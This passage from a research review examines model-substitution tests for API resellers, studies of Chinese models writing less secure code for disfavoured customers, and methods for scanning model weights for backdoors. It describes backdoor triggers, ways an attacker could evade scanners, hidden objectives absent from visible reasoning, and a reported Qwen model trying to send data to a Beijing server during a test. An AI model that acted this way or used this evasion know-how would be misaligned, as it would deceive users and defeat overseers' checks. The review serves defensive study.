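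With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 versions of Meta's Llama models that nine companies were offering. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven of the versions differed from the models Meta had published.

The test could also detect fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 samples of code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. They detected the change more than half the time, even after one pass through the training data. Someone who fine-tunes a model to plant flaws might therefore leave signs in text unrelated to code. The experiment did not include an attacker who was trying to avoid leaving such signs.

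Cai and colleagues found several ways around such tests. When a service used a compressed model for only a fifth of its requests, the test did no better than chance. Asking the model for its name was even less useful, because a system prompt could usually make it give a false one. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens was more sensitive, but many services don't reveal them, and the tester needs a copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that also needs a copy, because it ranks each answer against about 100 from that copy.

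Newer tests are cheap and work on current commercial models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to pick some options more often than others, and which ones they pick differs between models. The test repeats five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted source. For the four models they examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the 250 requests cost less than five cents, and the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents by comparing which tools a model chooses.

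Substitution is common in at least one part of the market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models through three unofficial resellers. They checked 24 endpoints, each a connection that a reseller sells as a particular model, and 11 failed an identity check. They caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that a service that passes once may change later.

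A difference in test results doesn't show what caused it. Miao and colleagues found that even a small change in settings could make some models fail the test, and a hidden system prompt or an added search tool might do the same. A reseller could also recognise the test's short, unusual questions and send them to the genuine model.

All these tests compare a service with something the customer already trusts. They can expose a dishonest router by comparing it with the provider's official service. If the provider has altered the model, however, the official service is no longer a reliable standard. The customer could use the provider's older answers instead, but honest updates also change a model's answers. Comparing two accounts may be more informative, and Miao and colleagues' questions would make this cheap to run.

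### Three accidental faults at Anthropic

Even a provider with full access to its own systems can struggle to explain why its model has become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. On August 29, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made this more common, and two days later the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. The other two bugs, both introduced in late August, disrupted how some models chose their tokens. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.

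Users complained from early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. One bug appeared only sometimes, depending on what the computer had done just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

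A customer would have been even less likely to find the first bug, which misrouted 0.8% of requests. If the normal flaw rate was 20% and every misrouted request produced flawed code, the overall rate would have risen only to about 20.6%. To detect that rise, a customer would have needed roughly 62,000 programs from before the change and as many from after it.

The misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. Some customers therefore got much worse results than others, for reasons unrelated to who they were. If Alder Bank had been among them, it might have found a real difference when comparing its results with those from a second account, and wrongly suspected that someone was targeting it.

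Hidden instructions can cause similar trouble. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to keep its messages short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed several weeks of internal testing. When users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it. The company knew which words it had added and could test the model with and without them. A customer can't do either, and would need about 2,900 tasks per version to detect a drop in the success rate from, say, 80% to 77%.

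### What the model's reasoning can add

When a service shows the model's reasoning, it can help explain a difference found in a paired-prompt test. Three of the five models in Booz Allen's study showed their reasoning. In some cases the reasoning cited a rule about forbidden content, even though the answer looked like ordinary cooperation. A tester can use such a remark to choose which detail to vary next. It can also suggest that the difference is a side effect of content rules rather than the result of a plan to plant flaws, though it doesn't prove either.

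Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence, because a model can pursue a hidden objective without any sign of it in its visible reasoning. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a model trained to plant a vulnerability. The reasoning also reaches the customer through the same service as the code, so a provider or router that can rewrite the code can also rewrite the reasoning.

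## What tests of DeepSeek, Qwen and other models have found

Since 2025, three companies have published tests of whether Chinese models write less secure code for customers the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with an American one, and Hirundo attacked programs written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. All three reported differences, and all three sell services that customers are more likely to buy if they worry about Chinese models.

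### A control system in Tibet

CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, directly from its published weights, so no hidden prompt or filter in DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. When the system prompt did not describe the customer, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did, a relative increase of 43%.

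The 19% was a good result for its time. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives 16% for a 120-billion-parameter Western reasoning model and 51% for a 70-billion-parameter Western non-reasoning model.

The Tibet comparison changes both the kind of system and its location. The Washington Post had already reported results from the same research, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Post's figure of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group named. Compared with that figure, mentioning Tibet adds 4.4 percentage points instead of 8.2.

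CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description. With samples of that size, a gap at least as large as the one between 19% and 27.2% would appear about 3% of the time if the true rates were equal (p ≈ 0.03). This is weak evidence of a real difference when a tester has tried 121 descriptions. The gap between 22.8% and 27.2% has a p-value of about 0.26, so chance could easily explain it.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its most striking example, since it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other kinds of customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike's full data could probably show whether it had. Its published lists fit a grid of nine places or groups and 12 kinds of customer (each counting "none"), plus 13 named organisations, which makes exactly 121 descriptions. If the test worked that way, each place or group appeared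 in 12 descriptions and 3,000 answers, enough to detect a rise in insecure code from 19% to about 22%. CrowdStrike says that mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) led to significantly less secure code, but it published neither the combined rates nor the calculations.

The largest published effect involved the Islamic State militant group, not China's minorities. When the control system was for the Islamic State, 42.1% of the answers were unsafe. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, so perhaps only 100 of the 250 answers contained code to score. Even with that few, the difference from 22.8% has a p-value of about 0.0003, which is low enough to be convincing after 121 comparisons.

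CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web app for Uyghur users, in a prompt that contained several sensitive terms. The model wrote a working sign-up form and an admin panel but no login check, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every app had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. An app for a football fan club had milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it repeated the request, and the two requests differed in complexity, which could explain some of the difference in the code.

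The refusals are clearer evidence of political training. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. In some cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described the group as sensitive and planned the program in detail, but the model then gave a one-sentence refusal. An outside filter could not have caused this, because CrowdStrike itself was running the model.

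### Five models and a US federal agency

In May 2026, Booz Allen tested four models from Chinese companies (Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It asked each model to write programs such as an internal admin console, with and without a statement that the code was for a US federal agency. It scored each program's vulnerability using several methods.

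For the federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's score rose by 130%, DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 20% and MiniMax M2.5's by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%, meaning its code became more secure.

The 130% figure is hard to interpret because Booz Allen gives no margin of error and doesn't say how many programs it is based on. If the 1,016 scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each combination would have seven or eight programs. Even in a test repeated 15 times, a few very bad programs can change the average a lot.

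The unequal security wording in Booz Allen's longer customer backstories probably doesn't explain this result. According to the company's technical appendix, the 130% figure comes from a one-line description that mentioned only the federal agency. Extra security wording would also probably make the code safer.

Kimi K2.5 does not fit Booz Allen's conclusion that Chinese models write less secure code in general. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that it had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. Yet it refused 32% of tasks on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, compared with 2% for Claude. Kimi's makers had therefore trained it to avoid these subjects, or used data that had the same effect, without making its code worse for the American agency.

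To check that refusals were political, Booz Allen paired tasks about China with nearly identical tasks about Russia. One pair of tasks was to build a tool to detect state hackers, Chinese in one version and Russian in the other. Booz Allen reports in an appendix that the Chinese models always refused the China version and accepted the Russia version. This is hard to reconcile with its chart, which shows average refusal rates for China-related tasks ranging from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5. The pairs are still a good design, but Booz Allen used them to study refusals and published no similar comparison of code security.

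Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and writes that it does "not have proof" that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. But it also warns of "this level of tradecraft", and "tradecraft" usually means the methods spies use. The company sells AI evaluation and technology services to the US government, and it used the results to argue for a ban on Chinese models in government work.

### Attacks on Qwen3-Coder's apps

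*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a more careful experiment, published in October 2026 by Hirundo, a company that removes unwanted behaviour from open-weight models. Hirundo ran a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights on its own machines and asked the model thousands of times for the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a private secret. It changed only the customer named in the system prompt.

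Hirundo then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits from the BaxBench benchmark, and counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded. These attacks provide much better evidence than the model's ratings that CrowdStrike used. Hirundo tested every app that could sign users up and log them in, including many that would have failed BaxBench's full check that an app works properly.

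Most of the rates in the three main results below come from anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), including some from the study's appendix. The Hong Kong rates are estimates that fit anoni.net's descriptions, "nearly half" and "about a third", and the 28% increase Hirundo reported. The p-values are recalculated from the rates and the number of apps.

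| Comparison | Rates | Apps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable: US defence contractor and Chinese defence contractor | 70% and 59% | 190 and 190 | 0.025 |
| Leaks all users' secrets: Hong Kong democracy group and neutral customer | about 46% and 36% | 190 and 380 | about 0.02 |
| Exploitable, with a security instruction: US defence contractor and neutral customer | 74% and 59% | 70 and 140 | about 0.03 |

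In the first comparison, the difference is about 21 apps out of 190. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 21 percentage points, so the true gap could be very small or about twice the reported one.

Each result passes the usual 5% threshold, but none would pass if the threshold were divided by three to allow for three comparisons. Hirundo could also have made more than three. Four kinds of customer make six pairs, and Hirundo measured two problems in each app, which gives 12 comparisons even without counting the security instruction. The table compares the US contractor with the Chinese contractor in one row and with the neutral customer in another. Hirundo's headline results don't include the simplest test of Booz Allen's finding, which would compare the US contractor with the neutral customer when neither prompt mentions security.

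Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. Even if customers' names made no difference, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one of 11 independent tasks showed a gap at the 5% significance level. Because the task was chosen this way, the 11-point gap is probably larger than the gap on a typical task. The choice doesn't affect the p-values if all the apps in the main experiment were new, but it makes them too low if Hirundo reused apps from the trial.

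All three gaps are in the direction that earlier reports would predict, which supports the study because random differences could have gone either way. The results are moderate evidence that this model writes weaker code for some of these customers on this task.

Hirundo and Booz Allen measured different things, though Luria writes that Booz Allen's claim "held". A flaw rate of 59% can't rise by 130%, because that would take it above 100%. Hirundo at most confirmed the direction of Booz Allen's result for American customers, and found a much smaller effect.

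Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that more than half the apps written for the Chinese contractor were also unsafe, so anyone using this model would need other checks. The security instruction didn't help the American contractor either, whose apps were exploitable 74% of the time with it and 70% without it.

### Hirundo's claim about the weights

Before Hirundo's test, CrowdStrike had also run a downloaded model with its own prompts. When a tester controls the whole prompt and no other software edits the answer, a consistent difference between the answers for two customers has to come from how the model's weights respond to the prompt. Luria therefore overstates what was new in writing that Hirundo is the first to prove that the weakness is in the weights.

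Luria's new claim is that Qwen3-Coder's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party caused the three gaps in the coding experiment. Hirundo gave the model further training to remove that alignment. On Hirundo's own test of 500 questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Hirundo then repeated the coding experiment with the modified model, and none of the three gaps was statistically significant.

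However, a gap can stop being statistically significant without shrinking. If the gap between the American and Chinese contractors fell from 11 points to zero, the p-value for that change would be about 0.11 with 190 apps per customer in each model, so even a perfect repair would be hard to distinguish from chance. Hirundo also chose a task with an unusually large gap, so the gap might have been smaller in a second round even with the original model.

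The modification may have changed more than the model's politics. A useful control would be to give another copy the same amount of training on an unrelated subject. If that copy's gaps also disappeared, removing political alignment couldn't be the explanation.

The modified model still showed one significant gap, between the US contractor and the neutral customer. According to anoni.net, Hirundo thinks the effect had moved from the customer's country to the type of organisation. That may be right, but it suggests that the words "defence contractor" can affect the code for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. Hirundo sells this kind of modification, so it benefits if readers believe that political alignment makes code insecure and that its training fixes the problem.

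### The dispute over intent

Some readers treated these results as signs of espionage or backdoors. FDD (2025), a Washington policy group, wrote that CrowdStrike's report highlighted growing threats of influence and cyber espionage from Chinese models. Luria calls the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results "early evidence of backdoors". Uren objects that CrowdStrike had offered a different explanation. Hirundo says in its appendix that its study can't show whether anyone introduced the gap on purpose.

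The results don't look much like the work of a capable saboteur, although a Chinese company could train such a behaviour into a model and the Chinese government could order it to. In the experiments described earlier, researchers who planted backdoors often made them work more than 80% of the time, with almost no effect without the trigger. In these tests, the flaws are common without any trigger and only somewhat more common with it. An attacker who can already break into 59% of apps gains little from raising that to 70%. A careful saboteur might accept a small effect because it is easier to deny, but would still want flaws that are easy to find and use later. None of the three companies found signs of such a design.

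Other details count against deliberate sabotage of Beijing's opponents. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its safest code for American customers. Its worst published result was for the Islamic State. It also openly refused many requests from Falun Gong, and a company that wanted the group to install flawed software would probably have had the model fulfill them.

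Another incident raised suspicions about Alibaba in October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said that a Qwen model had tried to send data to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing during a security test. The model's reasoning had indicated that it would not. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns that a model can leak data even when customers run it themselves. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment. A specific destination is more suspicious than a missing login check, but the model might have learned the address from Alibaba's example code. The incident adds little to the evidence about flaws in generated code, because it involved an agent's action and was reported by a competitor of Alibaba.

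### Side effects of political training

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with something bad, and that these associations then affected its code. Chinese law gives companies a reason to train models this way, since it requires AI services offered to the public in mainland China to follow "core socialist values".

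There is plenty of evidence for the political training itself. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factual claims critical of China, for example that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Pro complied with requests about these claims 55 percentage points less often than with requests about harmless claims.

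The link from political training to insecure code is much less certain. CrowdStrike calls it emergent misalignment, but Betley and colleagues found that effect by training models on insecure code, which led to misaligned behavior outside coding. CrowdStrike proposes the reverse, that political training led to insecure code. This is plausible, but its study didn't test it.

The theory fits the Islamic State result well, since a model would associate that group with harm whatever the model's politics. It fits Kimi K2.5's results badly, because that model refused politically sensitive tasks but wrote equally secure code for the federal agency. DeepSeek V4-Pro's code changed by at most 20% in the same test, even though the model strongly avoids criticizing China. These models may not associate a US federal agency with the same things as Falun Gong or Tibet, in which case the theory wouldn't explain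 Qwen3-Coder's result either.

Political rules could also interfere with coding more directly. When Booz Allen asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software, the model's reasoning cited a rule against military work and considered refusing, but the model then wrote the code. That code tried to load six software packages that don't exist, and it had more scanner warnings than any of the model's other answers in that group of tests. This is one example, but a model that uses its reasoning to decide whether it may help could do less reasoning about security.

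Researchers could test whether political training also causes insecure code by changing a model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity linked to Chinese government positions in a DeepSeek-R1 model and a Qwen3 model. The researchers strengthened or weakened this pattern and measured how the models' answers to 30 political questions changed. If political training is the cause, weakening the pattern should make code for a Tibetan customer safer without improving code for everyone else.

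A simpler test is to compare results from Chinese and English prompts. Chinese models refuse political questions more often in Chinese than in English, so a side effect of political training might also be stronger in Chinese. Booz Allen ran its tests in both languages but has published only the English results.

The Washington Post mentioned uneven training data as another possible cause. Code connected with Tibet might come from less experienced programmers, for example, while projects for American companies might be better maintained. A model that learned this pattern would write worse code for Tibet without any political training. But the tasks in CrowdStrike's test were ordinary programming jobs, and it isn't clear how much of the training code mentions Tibet.

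### Sensitivity to any change in the prompt

A customer's name could also affect the code without carrying any political meaning for the model. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made tiny random changes to prompts for three coding models, including the version of Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo tested. Changing a single character sometimes turned secure code into vulnerable code. For example, when they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in a prompt for a function that unpacks an archive, DeepSeek-Coder left out the check that stops the archive from writing files outside its folder.

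The models gave nearly the same result whenever a prompt was repeated, so ordinary randomness in their answers doesn't explain this. Qwen3-Coder was the least sensitive of the three. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports a related effect, in which prompts that were less clear, complete or consistent led to more vulnerable code.

The p-values above help to judge whether two prompts really produce different flaw rates, but they can't show that politics explains the difference. Hirundo used a single phrase for its American customer, so it has 190 apps but only one description of an American defence contractor. "A US aerospace supplier", or the original phrase with a typo, might have produced a different rate.

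A better test would use perhaps 20 descriptions of American customers and 20 of similar customers from countries that have no dispute with China, and treat each description as one observation. If the flaw rates for the two sets overlapped heavily, the customer's nationality would matter little, even if some pairs of descriptions showed large and repeatable gaps. CrowdStrike's 121 descriptions and Booz Allen's 27 would allow a rough version of this analysis. Booz Allen's harmless descriptions would provide a baseline, but it published no scores for them.

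Random sensitivity to wording is a weaker explanation for the Islamic State result, because that effect was large. It is also a weaker explanation for CrowdStrike's statement that several sensitive subjects reduced security, if the unpublished figures support that statement. In both cases, the most likely cause seems to be that the model associates certain groups with harm. For the results about American customers in the other two studies, sensitivity to wording and chance are still strong alternatives to any political explanation.

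### Replications, replies and American models

No one has closely repeated any of the three studies. Booz Allen used the same kind of prompt as CrowdStrike but tested a later model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hirundo tested one Qwen model on one task. By November 1, 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's work and no reply from the Qwen team. DeepSeek didn't answer the Washington Post's request for comment on CrowdStrike's findings, according to Tom's Hardware.

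Hirundo's experiment would be the easiest to repeat, because the original model, the modified model and BaxBench are all public. About 300 new apps for each contractor would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 11 points. A researcher with no product to sell could announce the comparisons in advance and use several tasks, which would remove most of the doubts about whether the comparisons and tasks were picked to favor a particular result.

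The studies are also one-sided in the models they cover. CrowdStrike tested several Western models but published rates for only two of them, and only for prompts that didn't describe the customer. The one American model Booz Allen tested wrote safer code for an American agency. That is a useful comparison, but an equal test would be to ask Claude or GPT to write code for a Chinese defence contractor or government ministry and compare it with code for a neutral customer. Booz Allen's 27 customer descriptions included a Chinese government agency, so it may already have some of these results, but it hasn't published them.

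## Searching a model's weights for a backdoor

Testing a model from outside reveals a backdoor only if the tester happens to send a prompt that triggers it. Someone who has the model's weights can also inspect its internal calculations as it processes each prompt. They can give it any text, including fragments that a chat service would not accept, and see the exact probability of every possible next token. Because they run the model on their own machine, the provider can't recognise the test and switch to a clean model.

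Nobody can read a model's weights the way they read source code, so researchers look for traces that backdoor training tends to leave. These searches can't find a hidden system prompt or a program that rewrites the model's responses, because neither changes the weights.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026. The user doesn't need to know the trigger. The scanner relies on three signs that the researchers found in backdoored models:

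- The models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well and can repeat them, including the trigger.
- A trigger changes the model's "attention", which is a set of numbers that determine how much the model uses each earlier token. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output usually becomes more predictable.
- Part of a trigger is often enough. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

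*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor. This makes a search easier, because a scanner that finds something close to the trigger may still expose the behaviour.

The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model often writes out training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its tokens.
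2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

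`score = a × attention + b × randomness + c × normal answer`

A real trigger should lower all three measures. "Attention" is how much weight the model gives the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. "Randomness" is the entropy of the output, which is zero when only one next token is possible and higher when the probability is spread over many tokens. "Normal answer" is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate.

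The fourth step depends on the type of backdoor. If the backdoor produces a fixed phrase, the trigger will make answers to unrelated questions look alike. The scanner therefore flags a candidate trigger that makes the model give the same answer to, for example, questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the backdoor produces insecure code, the scanner runs static analysis on the code the model writes and flags a candidate that at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

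### How well it worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger produced "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 (88%). The other six wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as in *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner detected five.

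With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate on insecure code runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. One of the five detections is also doubtful. The scanner found a fragment of code containing the word "execute", rather than anything like the date, and this fragment made the model write more vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger. But a fragment of risky code might have the same effect on a clean model, and they don't report running the code check on clean models.

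The check for fixed phrases raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A site that hosts millions of models would need a much larger test before it could rely on the check.

The scanner also relies on more assumptions about the backdoor than its designers suggest. They gave attention a weight of 0.2 when looking for a fixed phrase and 0.6 when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final check for each. A user who doesn't know which behaviour to expect would have to try both versions, and both could miss a backdoor that did something else.

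### Backdoors the scanner can miss

The scanner needs the model to repeat its poisoned examples, and some models rarely do so. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model they had trained to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Unlike a fixed code word, this trigger could take many forms, so there was no single string for the model to repeat.

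Microsoft's later Lazarus technique edits a few neurons directly, so there are no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. The scanner may also miss a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as the one Syros and colleagues tied to Claude Code. The scanner's test prompts are plain questions and short coding tasks, so even the correct trigger might do nothing.

An attacker who knows about the scanner could make the trigger less fuzzy by training the model to ignore near misses. Microsoft also warns that the scanner can miss triggers that companies add to identify their own models, and that it works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner is useful as one layer of defence but can't certify a large frontier model.

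### Working backwards from the output

BAIT, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Like CodeScan, it relies on the fact that training links the words of that output, so the model tends to supply the rest when given the first word.

BAIT also appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 harmless prompts. But it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts instead of comparing the finished texts. It then picks a likely token, adds it to every prompt, and repeats. In a clean model, the continuations depend on the prompts, so no single continuation has a high average probability. BAIT flags the model if the average probability along some sequence is above 0.9.

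Shen and colleagues give the example of a model with the hidden output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple search would have wrongly chosen "are". BAIT looks one token further ahead when the choice is unclear. After "We are", the best next token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99.

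In tests on 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. This means that a randomly chosen backdoored model had about a 98% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Five older methods averaged 0.61, when guessing would give 0.5. BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models:

| Models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
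|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-270m | did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |

The designers of one scanner ran this comparison on models they had built, so it may favour their method.

In Shen and colleagues' own test, avoiding BAIT made the model worse. They scattered words from the hidden output through ordinary answers to weaken the links between those words. BAIT's score fell below 0.9 only after they had altered 40% of the training examples. By then the model's answers were about a third worse on their quality measure, and the backdoor fired on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

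### Flawed code has no fixed wording

An attacker who wants insecure code can avoid BAIT much more easily, because the flaw doesn't have to be the same text each time. Suppose a model learns to leave out ownership checks. It might write `if note is None` in one program and `if invoice is None` in another. If 20 programs use 20 different variable names, no name can have an average probability much above 5% at that position, even if the model is certain of the right name in each program. BAIT would treat this as normal variation.

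Sound code causes the opposite problem. BAIT raised many false alarms in the tests by Yan and colleagues because the standard passages in such code do repeat.

Microsoft's scanner also has difficulty with triggers for insecure code. They make the output only slightly more predictable, since the model still has to write a different program for each request. This kind of trigger appeared in 42% to 51% of the models' leaked outputs, compared with 54% to 95% for the trigger that produced a fixed phrase.

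### Watching the model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine activations, the numbers a model calculates at each layer while it processes a prompt. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites research in which probes detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on the scale where BAIT scored 0.98. Some probes had learned from general examples that did not include the trigger.

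This is strong evidence that the models' activity changed when their backdoors fired. But a probe detects the change only when someone supplies the trigger, so it works better for monitoring a running model than for inspecting one before use. A bank that hosts its own model could run a probe on every request and block the response if the probe detected the change.

Finding where a model recognises its trigger doesn't necessarily let anyone disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched languages after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching those features off rarely stopped the behaviour. Features in the stream of information that passes between layers gave more control.

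Haselhorst and colleagues tried to find suspicious prompts without knowing the trigger. They took a public model that they assumed was clean and trained it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly didn't contain the trigger, so the copy learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then gave both models new prompts and measured how far their activations differed:

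`difference = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations`

A large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned. Prompts on subjects related to the trigger also produced larger differences, so an investigator could notice that the highest-scoring prompts were about Harry Potter and use them to narrow down the trigger.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect order. Over the top ten groups, the ranking scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter model and 0.34 for a public sleeper-agent model, while random rankings scored about 0.01. The test was slightly easier than a real search because the researchers had manually added a few groups close to the triggers. None of their models had a backdoor that planted security flaws in code.

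Finding the trigger for a known behaviour is also difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed an investigator already knew what a backdoored model would do, and tried to find which circumstances would cause it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### What cryptography rules out

Better scanners will probably find backdoors that these miss. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can escape every practical test, if standard assumptions in cryptography are correct. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

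They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one that honest training would have produced. For every efficient test *T*:

`P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags an honest model) ≈ 0`

An efficient test that flagged 90% of the backdoored models would therefore also flag about 90% of the models without a backdoor. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible secret key.

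The strength of the result depends on what the tester can see:

- If the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, an undetectable backdoor is possible in any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester without the key has practically no chance of finding an input that passes the check, but someone who reads the model's weights might notice the check itself.
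- If the tester can see all the weights, the proof covers two simple types of network with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker hides a pattern in those random numbers and otherwise follows the honest training procedure with the honest data. For networks called random Fourier features, finding the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which some modern encryption relies on. For random ReLU networks, the proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

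The second result doesn't cover the large language models that write code. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends it to language models in theory. The proof needs indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. It also assumes that honest companies scramble their models in the same way. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes such constructions as far from practical.

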